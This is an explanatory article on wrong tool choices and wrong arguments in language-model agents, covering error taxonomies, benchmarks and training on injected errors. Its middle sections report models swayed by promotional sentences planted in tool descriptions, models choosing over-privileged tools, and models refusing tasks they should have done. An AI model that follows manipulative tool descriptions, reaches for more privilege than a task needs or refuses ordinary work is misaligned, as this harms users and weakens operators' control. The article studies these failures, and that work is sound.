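# Wrong tools and wrong arguments in language-model agents, and whether training on injected errors makes them more reliable

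## How a tool call works and what kinds of error it can contain

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to carry out tasks. The model itself produces only text, so the agent needs tools to do things like look up an order or charge a card. Tools are ordinary software functions that the program can run. Developers give the model a list of tools, and the model responds to a request by naming one and filling in its arguments, the inputs the function needs. Engineers call this tool calling or function calling.

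An agent can call the wrong function, or call the right one with the wrong arguments. In a long conversation, it can also keep using a tool after the user's goal has changed or the tool has stopped working. Some developers try to prevent such errors through error injection, which means writing mistakes into artificial dialogues, usually followed by the correction, and training the model on the result. Whether this makes agents more reliable depends largely on the kind of error, and papers often use the same word for quite different things.

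### From request to result

Consider a company's customer-support agent with four tools:

- `search_ticket` finds the support tickets on a customer's account.
- `get_ticket_details` returns the status, priority and description of one ticket.
- `create_support_ticket` opens a new ticket.
- `make_payment` charges an amount to the customer's card.

The ticket tools are simplified versions of those that Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues (2026) used in *ToolWeave* to generate artificial support dialogues. The payment tool is an addition.

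A customer with the ID C-1182 writes that she cannot log in and needs help today. The program puts her message into a prompt together with a tool schema for each tool. A tool schema is a machine-readable description: it gives the tool's name, its purpose, and the names, types and constraints of its arguments. In JSON, a common text format for structured data, the schema for opening a ticket could look like this:

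```json
{
  "name": "create_support_ticket",
  "description": "Open a new ticket for a customer.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "requester_id": {"type": "string"},
      "issue_description": {"type": "string"},
      "urgency_level": {"enum": ["low", "medium", "high"]}
    },
    "required": ["requester_id", "issue_description"]
  }
}
```

The model then either replies in words or writes a call. A correct call here is:

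```json
{
  "name": "create_support_ticket",
  "args": {
    "requester_id": "C-1182",
    "issue_description": "Login fails after a password reset",
    "urgency_level": "high"
  }
}
```

The tool call is only text until the surrounding software parses it, checks it and runs the function. In business systems the function is often a thin wrapper around a REST API, a web interface through which one program sends requests to another. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) describes how the wrapper moves the arguments into the address or body of a web request. The wrapper then passes the response back to the model.

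Suppose the response contains the ticket number T-5530 and the status "open". The program adds this response to the prompt and runs the model again, and the model either gives the customer her ticket number or writes another call. If she also wants the ticket's details, the model has to copy T-5530 from the first result into a call to `get_ticket_details`. The model can get the argument name wrong here, because in the schemas that Khandelwal and colleagues use, the first tool returns the number as `ticket_id` and the second takes it as `support_ticket_identifier`.

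Systems differ in how much they check a call before running it. *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Salesforce, checked whether the software could parse the call, whether the tool was on the list, whether the argument names belonged to that tool, and whether the values had the right types. If a call failed, the model got a message with the valid options; otherwise the call ran. Models often repeated the same mistake without these messages, but tended to fix names and types at the next attempt when they received them.

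### Errors with a message and errors without one

Suppose the customer asks the agent to charge $201.40 to her credit card, and the model writes a `payment_amount` of 20140. Khandelwal and colleagues give this as an example of the errors that remained in the dialogues their system generated. The tool and argument name are right, and 20140 is a valid number, so all four checks pass. The payment system then charges a hundred times the requested amount and returns a confirmation.

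That is a silent error because the result looks normal. If the model had left out the amount, the software would have rejected the call with an error message, making the error explicit.

*Tools Fail* (2024) applied the distinction to faults in the tools themselves. It argues that bad inputs often produce an error message, while most tool failures do not. One of its experiments gave models a deliberately broken calculator. According to *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), the models often accepted its wrong answers, and a short warning in the prompt improved detection. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, uses "silent" more narrowly, for a wrong value that fits the schema, and excludes failures of the agent's own planning or reasoning. The broader sense is more useful here because, with both the overcharged customer and the broken calculator, nothing in the response shows the model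 that anything is wrong.

The two are not always distinct. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) ran an automatic checker over 53,078 recorded tool responses. Some of the responses it flagged contained error messages even though the network layer had marked them as successful. A program that checks only the status code would miss such an error, but a model that reads the text might notice it.

Better checking software catches only some silent errors. In a test with faults copied from real production incidents, the same checker caught 25 of the 30 that broke a rule about structured values, such as numbers or dates, but only 6 of the 27 that were inside plausible text. Success rates can also stay level while wrong data spreads through the system. Corrupted values spread in roughly one in five of the episodes where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those episodes still counted as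 passes.

### A taxonomy on three axes

The table sorts errors by where they lie, whether a message accompanies them, and where the cause sits.

| Where the error lies | What happens in the support agent | Explicit or silent | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The agent calls `find_ticket`, which does not exist | Explicit | Agent |
| Selection | The agent calls `search_ticket` when the customer wants the details of one known ticket | Silent | Agent |
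| Selection | The agent confirms a payment without having called any tool | Silent | Agent |
| Selection | The operator withdraws `make_payment` in mid-dialogue and the agent calls it anyway | Explicit | Tool list |
| Arguments | The agent omits `requester_id` | Explicit | Agent |
| Arguments | The agent writes 20140 for $201.40 | Silent | Agent |
| Arguments | The operator renames an argument and the agent uses the old name | Explicit | Tool list |
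| Order and timing | The agent asks for ticket details before it has a ticket number | Explicit | Agent |
| Order and timing | The agent opens a ticket before the customer has described the problem, and makes up a description | Silent | Agent |
| Order and timing | `create_support_ticket` opens the ticket but times out, and the agent opens a second one | Explicit | Tool |
| Reading the result | The tool returns "resolved" and the agent tells the customer "open" | Silent | Agent |
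| Reading the result | The tool returns last week's status and the agent passes it on | Silent | Tool |
| Reading the result | `make_payment` returns a server error and the agent reports success | Explicit | Tool |

The last column of the table is the least certain. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, argues that a silent failure belongs to the whole chain of agent, wrapper, API and tool, so one cannot always attribute it to the tool. Errors that look like the agent's own can also depend on other parts of the chain. When Bandlamudi and colleagues added one worked input to each tool description and changed nothing else, the share of test cases in which the model wrote an argument of the wrong type fell from 50% to 10%. "Agent" in the table therefore means only that the agent made the wrong move, whether or not a clearer schema would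 have prevented it.

### Where the published lists agree and differ

Four groups of researchers have published lists of such errors, and later papers borrow from them constantly.

Kokane and colleagues defined seven types of error and measured them in 13 models on 150 human-annotated requests. The best model, a GPT-4 version from early 2024, completed 73% of the requests. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025) defined five types in *CRITICTOOL*, drawn from errors that models made on existing benchmarks. Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025) defined eight in *ToolCritic*, each with an example dialogue about a bus booking, and used them to train a separate model that flags errors. Bandlamudi and colleagues sorted ten subtypes into four groups (tool invocation, input specification, output processing and tool execution), which they illustrated with calls to commercial software such as the ticketing system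 FreshService.

| | Kokane and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Hamad and colleagues | Bandlamudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Incorrect function name; insufficient calls | Tool selection; tool hallucination | Tool prediction; false confirmation, hesitation or invented information without a call | Incorrect tool identification |
| Arguments | Incorrect value, name or type | Parameter key; parameter value | Required arguments; optional arguments | Missing or incorrect parameter; type mismatch; value mismatch |
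| Order and timing | Repeated calls | None | Premature invocation | Recursive invocation |
| Reading the result | None | None | Observation reasoning | Malformed output; output over the token limit |
| Fault in the tool | None | Environment errors | None | Access error; server error |
| Format of the call | Invalid format | None | None | None |

ToolScan's list of error types has none for calling a real but unsuitable tool. "Incorrect function name" covers only invented names. Kokane and colleagues did see models confuse similar tools, such as two patent searches whose names differ by a few words, but they counted those cases as "insufficient calls" because the model never made the needed call. A reader who treats the "function name" score as a measure of choosing the right tool will therefore overestimate the model. The score for each error type is 1 − *e*/*N*, where *e* counts the calls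 with that error and *N* is the maximum number of steps, not the number the model took, so giving up early makes a model look more accurate than it is.

The lists also put the same mistake in different categories. If the agent leaves out `requester_id`, Kokane and colleagues count it as a wrong value, Huang and colleagues as a wrong key, and Bandlamudi and colleagues as a missing parameter. If the agent makes up an ID because the customer has not yet given one, Hamad and colleagues label the error premature invocation rather than an argument error, because their scheme labels only the primary error in a turn. Percentages for "argument errors" from two of these papers therefore can't be compared without reclassifying some errors.

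Repeating a call needlessly is a mild form of the same problem. ToolScan lists it as an error type, CriticTool describes it as a response to unstable tools, and in the REST study it often results from an uninformative reply such as "Bad request".

Later papers add to the confusion. *PALADIN* (2025) attributes seven error patterns to ToolScan, including "Tool Output Hallucination" and "Partial Tool Execution", but this list does not match ToolScan's. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, reproduces the seven types correctly but then groups invented function names with wrong numbers of calls as failures to identify the tool. These are different errors, since an agent that calls the right function twice has identified the tool correctly.

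None of the four lists has a type for a tool that silently returns wrong data or for a change in the tools available. The environment errors in CriticTool and the execution errors in the REST study are timeouts, refused permissions and server failures, which normally produce an explicit error.

The lists do cover silent argument errors, but even people looking for them can easily miss them. In the bus dialogues that Hamad and colleagues wrote to illustrate their categories, the traveller wants to go from Vancouver to Seattle. In the example of an unwanted optional argument, the agent also searches in the wrong direction, from Seattle to Vancouver, but the explanation mentions only the optional argument. In a sample support dialogue that Khandelwal and colleagues present as a good one, the agent opens a ticket with high urgency and later searches for it with the filter "medium", which nobody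 requested. The simulated tool returns the ticket anyway, though a real database would probably have returned nothing.

### Whether models notice a wrong call

CriticTool is the most direct test of what models do after a tool error. Huang and colleagues took correct sequences of calls from two existing benchmarks, cut each off at a random step, and often replaced the last call with a faulty one. The model under test then had to say whether something was wrong, name the kind of error, and produce the right call. When the fault was in the environment, the model had to retry the failed call a limited number of times, then either move on or stop and tell the user. Of the 1,490 cases in the base set, 1,316 concern the agent's last call and 174 concern a fault in the environment.

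Results for GPT-4o, the best of 14 models overall, differed sharply by type of error:

| Injected error | Recognised (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing but wrong tool | 23 | 59 |
| Invented tool | 98 | 70 |
| Wrong or missing argument name | 80 | 93 |
| Wrong argument value | 86 | 90 |

No model recognised a wrong choice among real tools more than 37% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 10% of the time. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between explicit and silent errors. An invented tool or a malformed argument usually triggers an error message, while an unsuitable tool with valid arguments returns an ordinary result. By the same reasoning, the 86% for wrong values is no reason for confidence about the $20,140 payment, because many of the injected values were ones that a tool would reject. GPT-4o also wrote a suitable next call far more often than it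 recognised the wrong one. Models can therefore recover from an error without recognising it, which is acceptable for a lookup but much less so for a payment.

Models make the same kinds of errors that they fail to notice. In the paper's own runs on a multi-turn benchmark, GPT-4o chose the wrong existing tool 70 times, gave an argument the wrong value 6 times, and never invented a tool or an argument name.

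These numbers have several limitations. The models date from 2024, and newer ones are much stronger. GPT-4o itself wrote many of the injected errors and simulated some of the tool responses, which the paper acknowledges as a source of bias. The errors also came from a script rather than from the model under test, and a model may find its own mistakes harder to notice. Faults in the environment carry half the weight in the overall score but make up about an eighth of the base cases, so a ranking by overall score is a poor guide to how well models catch their own wrong calls.

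A model can learn to write correct calls yet remain almost unable to recover from an incorrect one. Three models fine-tuned specifically for tool use did worst of all the models tested. ToolACE-8B scored 9.4 overall and ToolLLaMA2-7B 0.1, against 58.0 for LLaMA3.1-8B, a general model of similar size. Huang and colleagues blame narrow training data for damaging the models' general abilities. Part of the gap is probably due to format, since the test required strict JSON and these models followed its instructions badly.

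### Three ways to inject an error

Researchers put errors into dialogues both to train models and to test them, and they do it in three ways.

**Agent-error injection** adds a wrong call by the agent to the dialogue, usually followed by feedback and a corrected call. Khandelwal and colleagues do this with pairs of similar tools: the agent calls `search_ticket` instead of `get_ticket_details`, gets an unhelpful response, and then makes the right call.

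In **tool-fault injection**, the agent's call is correct, but the tool returns a failure or corrupted data. *PALADIN* trains agents on execution errors of this kind. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* reviews ToolMaze, a benchmark whose faults are either explicit or silent and either temporary or permanent. On ToolMaze, recovery suffers most when the faults are silent.

In **tool-list perturbation**, researchers change the tools' names, their descriptions or which tools the agent sees. Huang and colleagues add irrelevant tools to the list and degrade the documentation. Khandelwal and colleagues replace function names with labels such as `func_01`, and in some dialogues hide a tool until the user supplies its schema.

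The three kinds of error call for different behaviour. If the agent made a wrong call, it should change the call. If the call timed out, it should usually send the same call again, and if that fails, use another tool or tell the customer. If the tool has disappeared from the list, neither changing nor repeating the call will help. A model that has learned from a thousand examples that an error message means its arguments are wrong has learned a rule that is false for timeouts, so success with one kind of injected error is weak evidence of success with the others.

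The labels papers give their injected errors don't reliably show which kind of error they used. Khandelwal and colleagues describe their "failure injection" as a simulation of real-world API faults, but most of the errors listed in their appendix are wrong calls by the agent. ReliabilityBench, another benchmark in the same review, injects timeouts and rate limits alongside "schema drift", which belongs with changes to the tool list.

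### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing model further to imitate example dialogues. For each token *x*ₜ (a word or part of a word) in an example, the model assigns a probability to that token given everything before it, and training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss −Σ *m*ₜ log *p*_θ(*x*ₜ | *x*₍<ₜ₎). The factor *m*ₜ is 1 for tokens that the model should learn to produce and 0 for tokens that serve only as context. Hamad and colleagues, for instance, counted only the response towards the loss, not the dialogue before it. The choice of *m*ₜ matters when errors are injected, because if the tokens of a deliberately wrong call count towards the loss, the model is trained to make that call.

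In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable, without example answers to imitate. Formally, RL maximises the expected reward E[*R*(τ)] over the model's own attempts τ. In the support agent, the reward could be 1 if the right ticket exists at the end and the customer has paid the right sum, and 0 otherwise. The attempts are on-policy data, meaning that the model produced them in its current state of training, so they contain the errors it actually makes, whereas an SFT dataset is fixed beforehand and contains whatever errors its designers thought of. However, RL depends on the reward, and training will not discourage a silent error that the scoring program cannot detect.

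### Two families of benchmarks

Most of the evidence on error-injected training comes from two families of tests. One is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public ranking of models by how well they call functions. Patil, Mao, Yan and their co-authors reported in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the best models of the time did very well on single calls but still had trouble with memory and long tasks.

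The part that matters here is the multi-turn section from the third version. It has 800 dialogues in four categories of 200:

- **Base**: the request is complete and every tool is present.
- **Missing function**: no suitable tool is available, and the model must not invent one.
- **Missing parameter**: the user has left out something necessary, and the model has to ask.
- **Long context**: the dialogue contains a large amount of extra information.

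The benchmark runs the calls in a live environment and gives credit for a dialogue only if every step is correct, so small models score low. Khandelwal and colleagues measured 9.25% for Llama-3.1-8B before any extra training. Each dialogue counts for half a percentage point in its category and an eighth of a point overall, so a model that gains two points in one category has got only four more dialogues right.

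Huang and colleagues describe the same version as 200 basic dialogues plus 800 harder ones, so the total depends on the source. The leaderboard has since moved to a fourth version in which, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL* page, multi-turn dialogues count for only 30% of the overall score, so an "overall BFCL" figure and a "BFCL multi-turn" figure measure different things. The missing-function category tests one of the three kinds of injection, a gap in the tool list, but none of the four categories tests a tool that breaks.

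Shunyu Yao, Noah Shinn and colleagues began the tau-bench series of benchmarks, in which a second language model plays a customer of, say, an online shop or an airline. The agent talks to this simulated customer, has to follow a written company policy, and uses tools that read and change a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. A payment of $20,140 would fail that comparison even though no tool returned an error, so this design has an advantage in catching silent errors that change records. An unnecessary or mistaken lookup doesn't change the database and so doesn't lower the score, which makes the score a poor measure of how many wrong calls the agent made along the way. Yao and colleagues also introduced a stricter measure, pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at one task.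 An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of only about 43%.

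## Why agents choose the wrong tool

The software around the support agent can check that a tool exists, but not that it is the tool the customer needs, so it catches made-up tool names but misses most other selection errors. Many published rates for these errors are easy to misread because they are shares of a model's errors or failed tasks, not of all its calls. A good model can have a high share of one kind of error because it makes few others.

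### Inventing a tool

A model can call a tool that isn't on the agent's list, such as `find_ticket` when the list contains `search_ticket`. The model writes tool names token by token, like any other text, so it can produce a name that would be common in ticketing software but doesn't match the one it was given. The call then returns an error message.

Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, tested 24 models on 1,750 requests that required real web APIs. They sorted selection errors into invented tools, omitted tools and extra tools. The table shows five of the models. F1 combines the share of called tools that were right with the share of required tools that the model called.

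| Model | Selection F1 | Invented (% of selection errors) | Omitted (%) | Extra (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 83.9 | 0 | 86 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3 | 0.4 | 80 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.8 | 44 | 52 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 48.8 | 38 | 52 | 10 |

Invented tools made up a larger share of selection errors for GPT-4o than for any of the other 23 models, but GPT-4o also had the best F1. If the distance from a perfect F1 is a rough measure of all selection errors, invented tools account for about 5 points of that distance for GPT-4o and about 21 for Qwen2.5-72B, although the two models' shares of invented tools are nearly the same. Zhang and Zhu call Gemini 2.0 Pro "highly conservative" because it never invented a tool, but by the same measure it made more unnecessary calls than GPT-4o and omitted more necessary ones.

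Omission was the most common selection error in every model. Like ToolScan, the scheme has no category for calling a real but unsuitable tool, so some of the errors labelled as omissions are probably wrong choices of tool.

Developers can rule out invented tool names altogether. *ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a different system from ToolWeave, gave each of almost 47,000 APIs a short code and blocked any token that could not continue a valid code. The model can then name only real tools, but it still has to name one. A misunderstanding that would have produced the invented name `find_ticket` and an error message may instead produce a valid call to the wrong tool, with no error message.

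Training on ordinary examples of correct calls also improves tool selection. When Zhang and Zhu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on their training set of 15,790 tasks, its selection F1 rose from 53 to 98. On three outside benchmarks, selection precision rose by between 2 and 26 points across four fine-tuned Qwen models. A study of error injection therefore needs a comparison model trained on a similar amount of correct data. Otherwise, researchers may credit the injected errors with gains that the correct calls would have produced on their own.

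### Confusing two similar tools

If the agent calls `search_ticket` when the customer wants the details of one known ticket, the software runs the search and returns a list of her tickets, with no error message.

Large collections create many more chances for such confusion. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to choose among their 47,000 APIs. The model failed roughly half of the requests that needed one tool and roughly half of the hardest requests, which needed several tools from different categories. A wrong tool was the first error in 71% of the single-tool failures and in 95% of the failures on the hardest requests.

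Fang and colleagues gave each failure only one label. They checked first whether the agent had taken the right number of steps, then whether its tools matched a reference solution, and only then whether the arguments were right. Argument errors made up 10–20% of failures on the simpler requests but 4.9% on the hardest, a drop the researchers call artificial.

A made-up example shows how this happens. Say an agent gets the arguments wrong in 20% of the calls for which it has chosen the right tool:

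- If it chooses the wrong tool in 50 of 100 calls, the other 50 contain 10 argument errors. Arguments then account for 10 of 60 errors, or 17%.
- If it chooses the wrong tool in 90 of 100 calls, the other 10 contain 2 argument errors. Arguments then account for 2 of 92 errors, or 2%.

The agent is equally bad at arguments in both cases. In general, if *w* is the rate of wrong tools and *a* is the rate of argument errors among calls to the right tool, then argument errors' share of failures is (1 − *w*)*a* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)*a*), which shrinks as *w* grows. Fang and colleagues suggest that their model handles arguments fairly well once it has found the right tool. That may be true, but we would need *a* to check, and they report shares of failures instead.

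The 71% and 95% may also overstate how often the model chose an unsuitable tool. A tool counts as wrong if it differs from the one in the reference solution, and a collection of this size contains many near-duplicates. One of the paper's examples involves three body-mass-index calculators that differ mainly in the units they accept.

### Trusting an attractive description

When two tools both seem to fit, the model has little information to choose by except their names and descriptions, and whoever offers a tool can describe it however they like. To test how much the wording matters, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, took 258 single-call requests from BFCL, each with one suitable tool, and added a second tool that was identical except for an edited description.

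The order of the tools affected which one the models used, even when neither tool was edited. Given two identical tools, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, sometimes calling both. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second. The researchers therefore ran each request with the tools in both orders, which gave 516 test cases. The table shows the ratio of correct uses of the edited tool to correct uses of the original.

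| Added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| It is the most effective function and "should be called whenever possible" | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| It is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| A usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI trusts it | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Over 100,000 users trust it | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| All of these, in a longer description | 12.2 | 11.2 |

In a larger test with ten models, o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, still favored the tool with the assertive sentence. It correctly used that tool in 87.2% of cases and the original in 0.0%.

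None of this produces an error message, and it would barely change an accuracy score. GPT-4.1 used at least one of the two tools correctly in 79% of cases with the assertive sentence and 81% with identical descriptions. The choice was also harmless because both tools did the same thing. The experiment shows what decides a model's choice between equivalent tools, but not whether an assertive sentence can draw it away from the right tool to an unsuitable one.

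Faghih and colleagues varied the tools' descriptions but left their names almost unchanged. A familiar name could also mislead a model, particularly if fine-tuning has taught the model to associate it with a different function. Labels such as `func_01`, which Khandelwal and colleagues use in their dialogues, give no clue to the tool's function, so the model has to rely on the description.

Tool descriptions are often poor even when nobody is trying to promote the tool. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites a survey that found at least one quality problem in 97.1% of the descriptions of 856 tools. The tools came from 103 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents.

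GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are old models. Newer ones have been tested for a related error, choosing a tool with more power than the task requires. If the support agent also had an administrator's tool that could read and delete any record, using it to look up one ticket would be such an error. The lookup would succeed without an error message unless the operator had set permissions to prevent it.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models, always giving them a lower-privilege tool that was sufficient for the task. Six chose over-privileged tools more than 30% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Tool failures made these choices more common. GPT-5.2 chose an over-privileged tool 5 times at first, then 13 and 35 times as failures accumulated.

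*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026) reported new measurements for five of the larger models and tested the effect of stating each tool's privilege class and cost in its description.

| Model | Over-privileged choices (%) | Change with privilege and cost stated (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | −0.4 (not significant) |
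| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | −3.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | −12.5 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | −12.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | −19.3 |

On this measure, the problem has almost disappeared in the best of these models but remains common in others, including a very large one. The rates also depend on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 55.9% in the earlier test and 12.9% in the later one. These tests used honest descriptions, so they don't measure how much less a sales pitch sways current models than it swayed GPT-4.1.

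Models could be trained to pay less attention to tool descriptions, but then accurate information about privileges would presumably help less too. Faghih and colleagues also doubt that this would be enough, because nothing guarantees that a description matches what the tool does. They propose giving agents a record of how each tool has behaved in past use, kept by a trusted third party or agreed on by many agents.

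### Calling too early

A customer asks the agent to take payment for her repair but does not give the amount. The agent should ask her for it. The software would reject a call without an amount, but if the model makes up a plausible one, the payment goes through.

*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes WildToolBench, a benchmark based on patterns in real user logs. It has 1,024 tasks, four in each of 256 dialogues. In a quarter of the tasks, the user has left out something necessary and the model should ask for it. The best of 57 models, Gemini-2.0-Thinking, got 52% of these tasks right, and GPT-5 got 32%. The usual mistake was to call a tool instead of asking.

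Always asking for a missing detail would not work either, because the detail is often earlier in the conversation. If the customer gave her ID in her first message, the agent should use it instead of asking again. When the detail was more than two turns back, every model completed fewer than half the tasks. The agent has to work out whether the customer never gave the detail or whether it has lost track of it, and the software does not check for either case.

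### Repeating a call

An agent may look up a ticket, get the answer, and look it up again. Each call is valid on its own, so the software normally runs both. A second lookup wastes a little time, but a second `create_support_ticket` creates a duplicate ticket, and a second `make_payment` charges the customer twice unless the payment system recognises the repeat.

In WildToolBench, redundant calls account for almost the same number of failed tasks for Gemini-2.0-Thinking (92) and Grok-4 (91). They make up a larger share of Gemini's failures (23%, against 18% for Grok) because Gemini failed fewer tasks overall, 399 to Grok's 511. GPT-5 failed about 165 tasks through redundant calls, or 32% of its failures.

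Some of those calls may have been harmless. WildToolBench compares an agent's calls with a list of every acceptable sequence and stops at the first mismatch, so an agent can fail a task because of one extra check, even if it would have gone on to finish the task correctly. GPT-5 completed all four tasks in only 5.9% of the dialogues, but Yu and colleagues list its score as 96.7% on the telecom part of tau²-bench, a successor to tau-bench. They argue that simulated customers make such tests too easy. The scoring probably also contributes to the gap, since redundant lookups don't lower the score on tau²-bench.

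### Acting when the agent should not, and refusing when it should

An agent can be wrong about whether to call a tool at all. For example, it might run another ticket search after a customer thanks it for its help, or say it can't open a ticket when she asks for one. The software doesn't catch either error, because the search is a valid call and the refusal contains no call to check.

Yu and colleagues describe "cautious" models, such as Gemini-2.0-Thinking, that tend to refuse, and "eager" models, such as Grok-4, that tend to act wrongly. Their percentages are shares of failed tasks. The table adds the approximate number of tasks behind each percentage and the success rates on three types of task.

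| | Gemini-2.0-Thinking | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks, out of 1,024 | 399 | 511 |
| "Refusal" | 24.56% (98 tasks) | 3.72% (19 tasks) |
| "Wrong name / missing info" | 8.02% (32 tasks) | 24.07% (123 tasks) |
| "Wrong refusal" | 3.26% (13 tasks) | 17.03% (87 tasks) |
| Success when one call was due | 57% | 59% |
| Success when a question was due | 52% | 34% |
| Success when no tool was needed | 95% | 66% |

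The paper does not define these labels. "Wrong refusal" seems to mean that the model called a tool when it should have just replied, because for both Grok-4 and Gemini the number of "wrong refusals" equals the number of failed tasks in which no tool was needed. If the label instead meant another form of caution, as its name suggests, Grok-4 would be about as prone to refuse as Gemini.

The error category "Wrong name / missing info" combines choosing the wrong tool with acting on incomplete information. It accounts for 30.67% of the failures of xLAM-2-70B and 30.97% of those of Watt-8B, both of which were trained specifically for tool use. Yu and colleagues treat these errors mainly as wrong names and conclude that specialisation can make a model brittle. However, the same two models failed 71% and 77% of the tasks that required asking a question, so many of the errors may have been calls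 to a suitable tool made before the model had the information it needed. Training data in which a call is nearly always the right answer could cause such premature calls. Not all specialised models call tools too readily. Hammer2.1-7B was right on 95% of the tasks without a tool, and 38% of its failures were refusals.

Earlier turns in the dialogue also influence the decision. Accuracy fell by as much as 30% as the user switched more often between types of request. Yu and colleagues say this is partly because dialogues with many switches contain harder tasks, and partly because a model that has just called a tool tends to call one again, even if the next message needs only a reply.

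Reducing refusals often increases wrong actions, but not by the same amount. Because Grok-4 called tools more readily than Gemini, it scored only two or three points higher on tasks that required one call, but 29 points lower on tasks that required none. Both models date from 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models.

How cautious an agent should be depends on the tool. Let *p* be the probability that a call is right, *W* the harm from making a wrong call, and *R* the harm from not making a right one. Calling is better on average if (1 − *p*)*W* < *pR*, which means *p* > *W*/(*W* + *R*). If a needless ticket search is a tenth as bad as failing to help, the agent should search whenever *p* is above 9%. If a wrong payment is fifty times as bad as an unnecessary request for confirmation, the agent should charge the card only when *p* is above 98%. WildToolBench counts every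 failed task equally, which amounts to setting *W* = *R* and using a 50% threshold for both tools.

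## How wrong arguments arise and spread

An agent that has chosen the right tool can still fill in its arguments wrongly. Software catches some of these errors before the call runs, but not wrong values that look plausible. Later calls may then reuse such a value, so one error can make the whole task fail.

### Five kinds of wrong argument

An agent can leave out an argument, add one that nobody asked for, misname one, give a value of the wrong type, or give a wrong value of the right type. The table has an example of each. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the first three in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Bandlamudi and colleagues recorded the fourth, and the fifth is the support agent's payment error.

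| Class | Request | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The gender of someone named Alex from the United States | `predict_gender(names="Alex")` | An answer that ignores the country |
| Extra | Tech jobs, with no country mentioned | `google_jobs_search(query="tech industry", gl="us")` | A search limited to the US |
| Misnamed | Page 5 of a forum board's threads | `get_threads(board="mu", page_size="5")` | An error about the unexpected argument `page_size` |
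| Mistyped | 100 results per page | `per_page="100"` | Text where the tool expects a whole number |
| Wrongly valued | Charge $201.40 | `make_payment(payment_amount=20140)` | A confirmation |

Bandlamudi and colleagues counted argument errors in 629 test cases with business software whose tools took up to 41 arguments. Mistral-Large got an argument's type wrong in 20% of cases and a value wrong in 18%. It omitted an argument in 9% and made up an argument name in 1%. Llama-3.1-405B made all four errors more often, in 45%, 44%, 19% and 8% of cases, respectively. Both models date from 2024.

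Natural language made the task harder. The agent got a value wrong in 8% of cases when the request was a stilted list of arguments and values, and in 31% when the request was among the most fluent.

The worked examples in tool descriptions that reduced type errors also cut wrong values from 33% to 7%, and missing and misnamed arguments each fell from 21% to 1%. The paper illustrates the improvement with a request to open a ticket for the email address hy@wd.net, but the improved call contains hy@wdy.net. That may be a typing error in the paper. If the model wrote it, the improved call still has a wrong value, a well-formed address that may belong to somebody else.

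### Where a value comes from

A value's provenance is its origin. Every value in a tool call should come from the user, an earlier tool result, or a stated default, such as an instruction to use "medium" urgency unless the customer says otherwise. A value with no such source is invented, even if it is correct.

Khandelwal and colleagues use this idea when they generate dialogues. Before generating the text, they plan whether each argument will come from the user or from earlier results and context. They added this step because more than half of the dialogues from earlier generators contained arguments without a source.

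In the tool call that opens a support ticket, the agent can copy the ID C-1182 from the customer's message. It infers the "high" urgency from her need for help today. The source of the description, "Login fails after a password reset", is less clear. If she wrote only that she could not log in, the agent invented the reset, and a technician may start looking in the wrong place.

An argument can also be wrong even when the agent has copied its value correctly from an earlier result. Khandelwal and colleagues describe generators that link `create_support_ticket` to `cancel_movie_ticket` because both use an argument called `ticket_id`. An agent that followed this link would pass a support ticket's ID to a tool that needs a movie ticket's ID.

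### A payment that is wrong by a factor of 100

Some payment systems take amounts in cents, so a call to one of them that records $201.40 as 20140 is correct. If the field is in dollars, the same call overcharges the customer by $19,938.60. In that case, the digits come from the customer's amount, but the agent has converted it to the wrong unit.

A limit on the amount would catch some errors that a type check misses. With a limit of $5,000, the software would reject 20140 but accept 2000 for a $20 charge.

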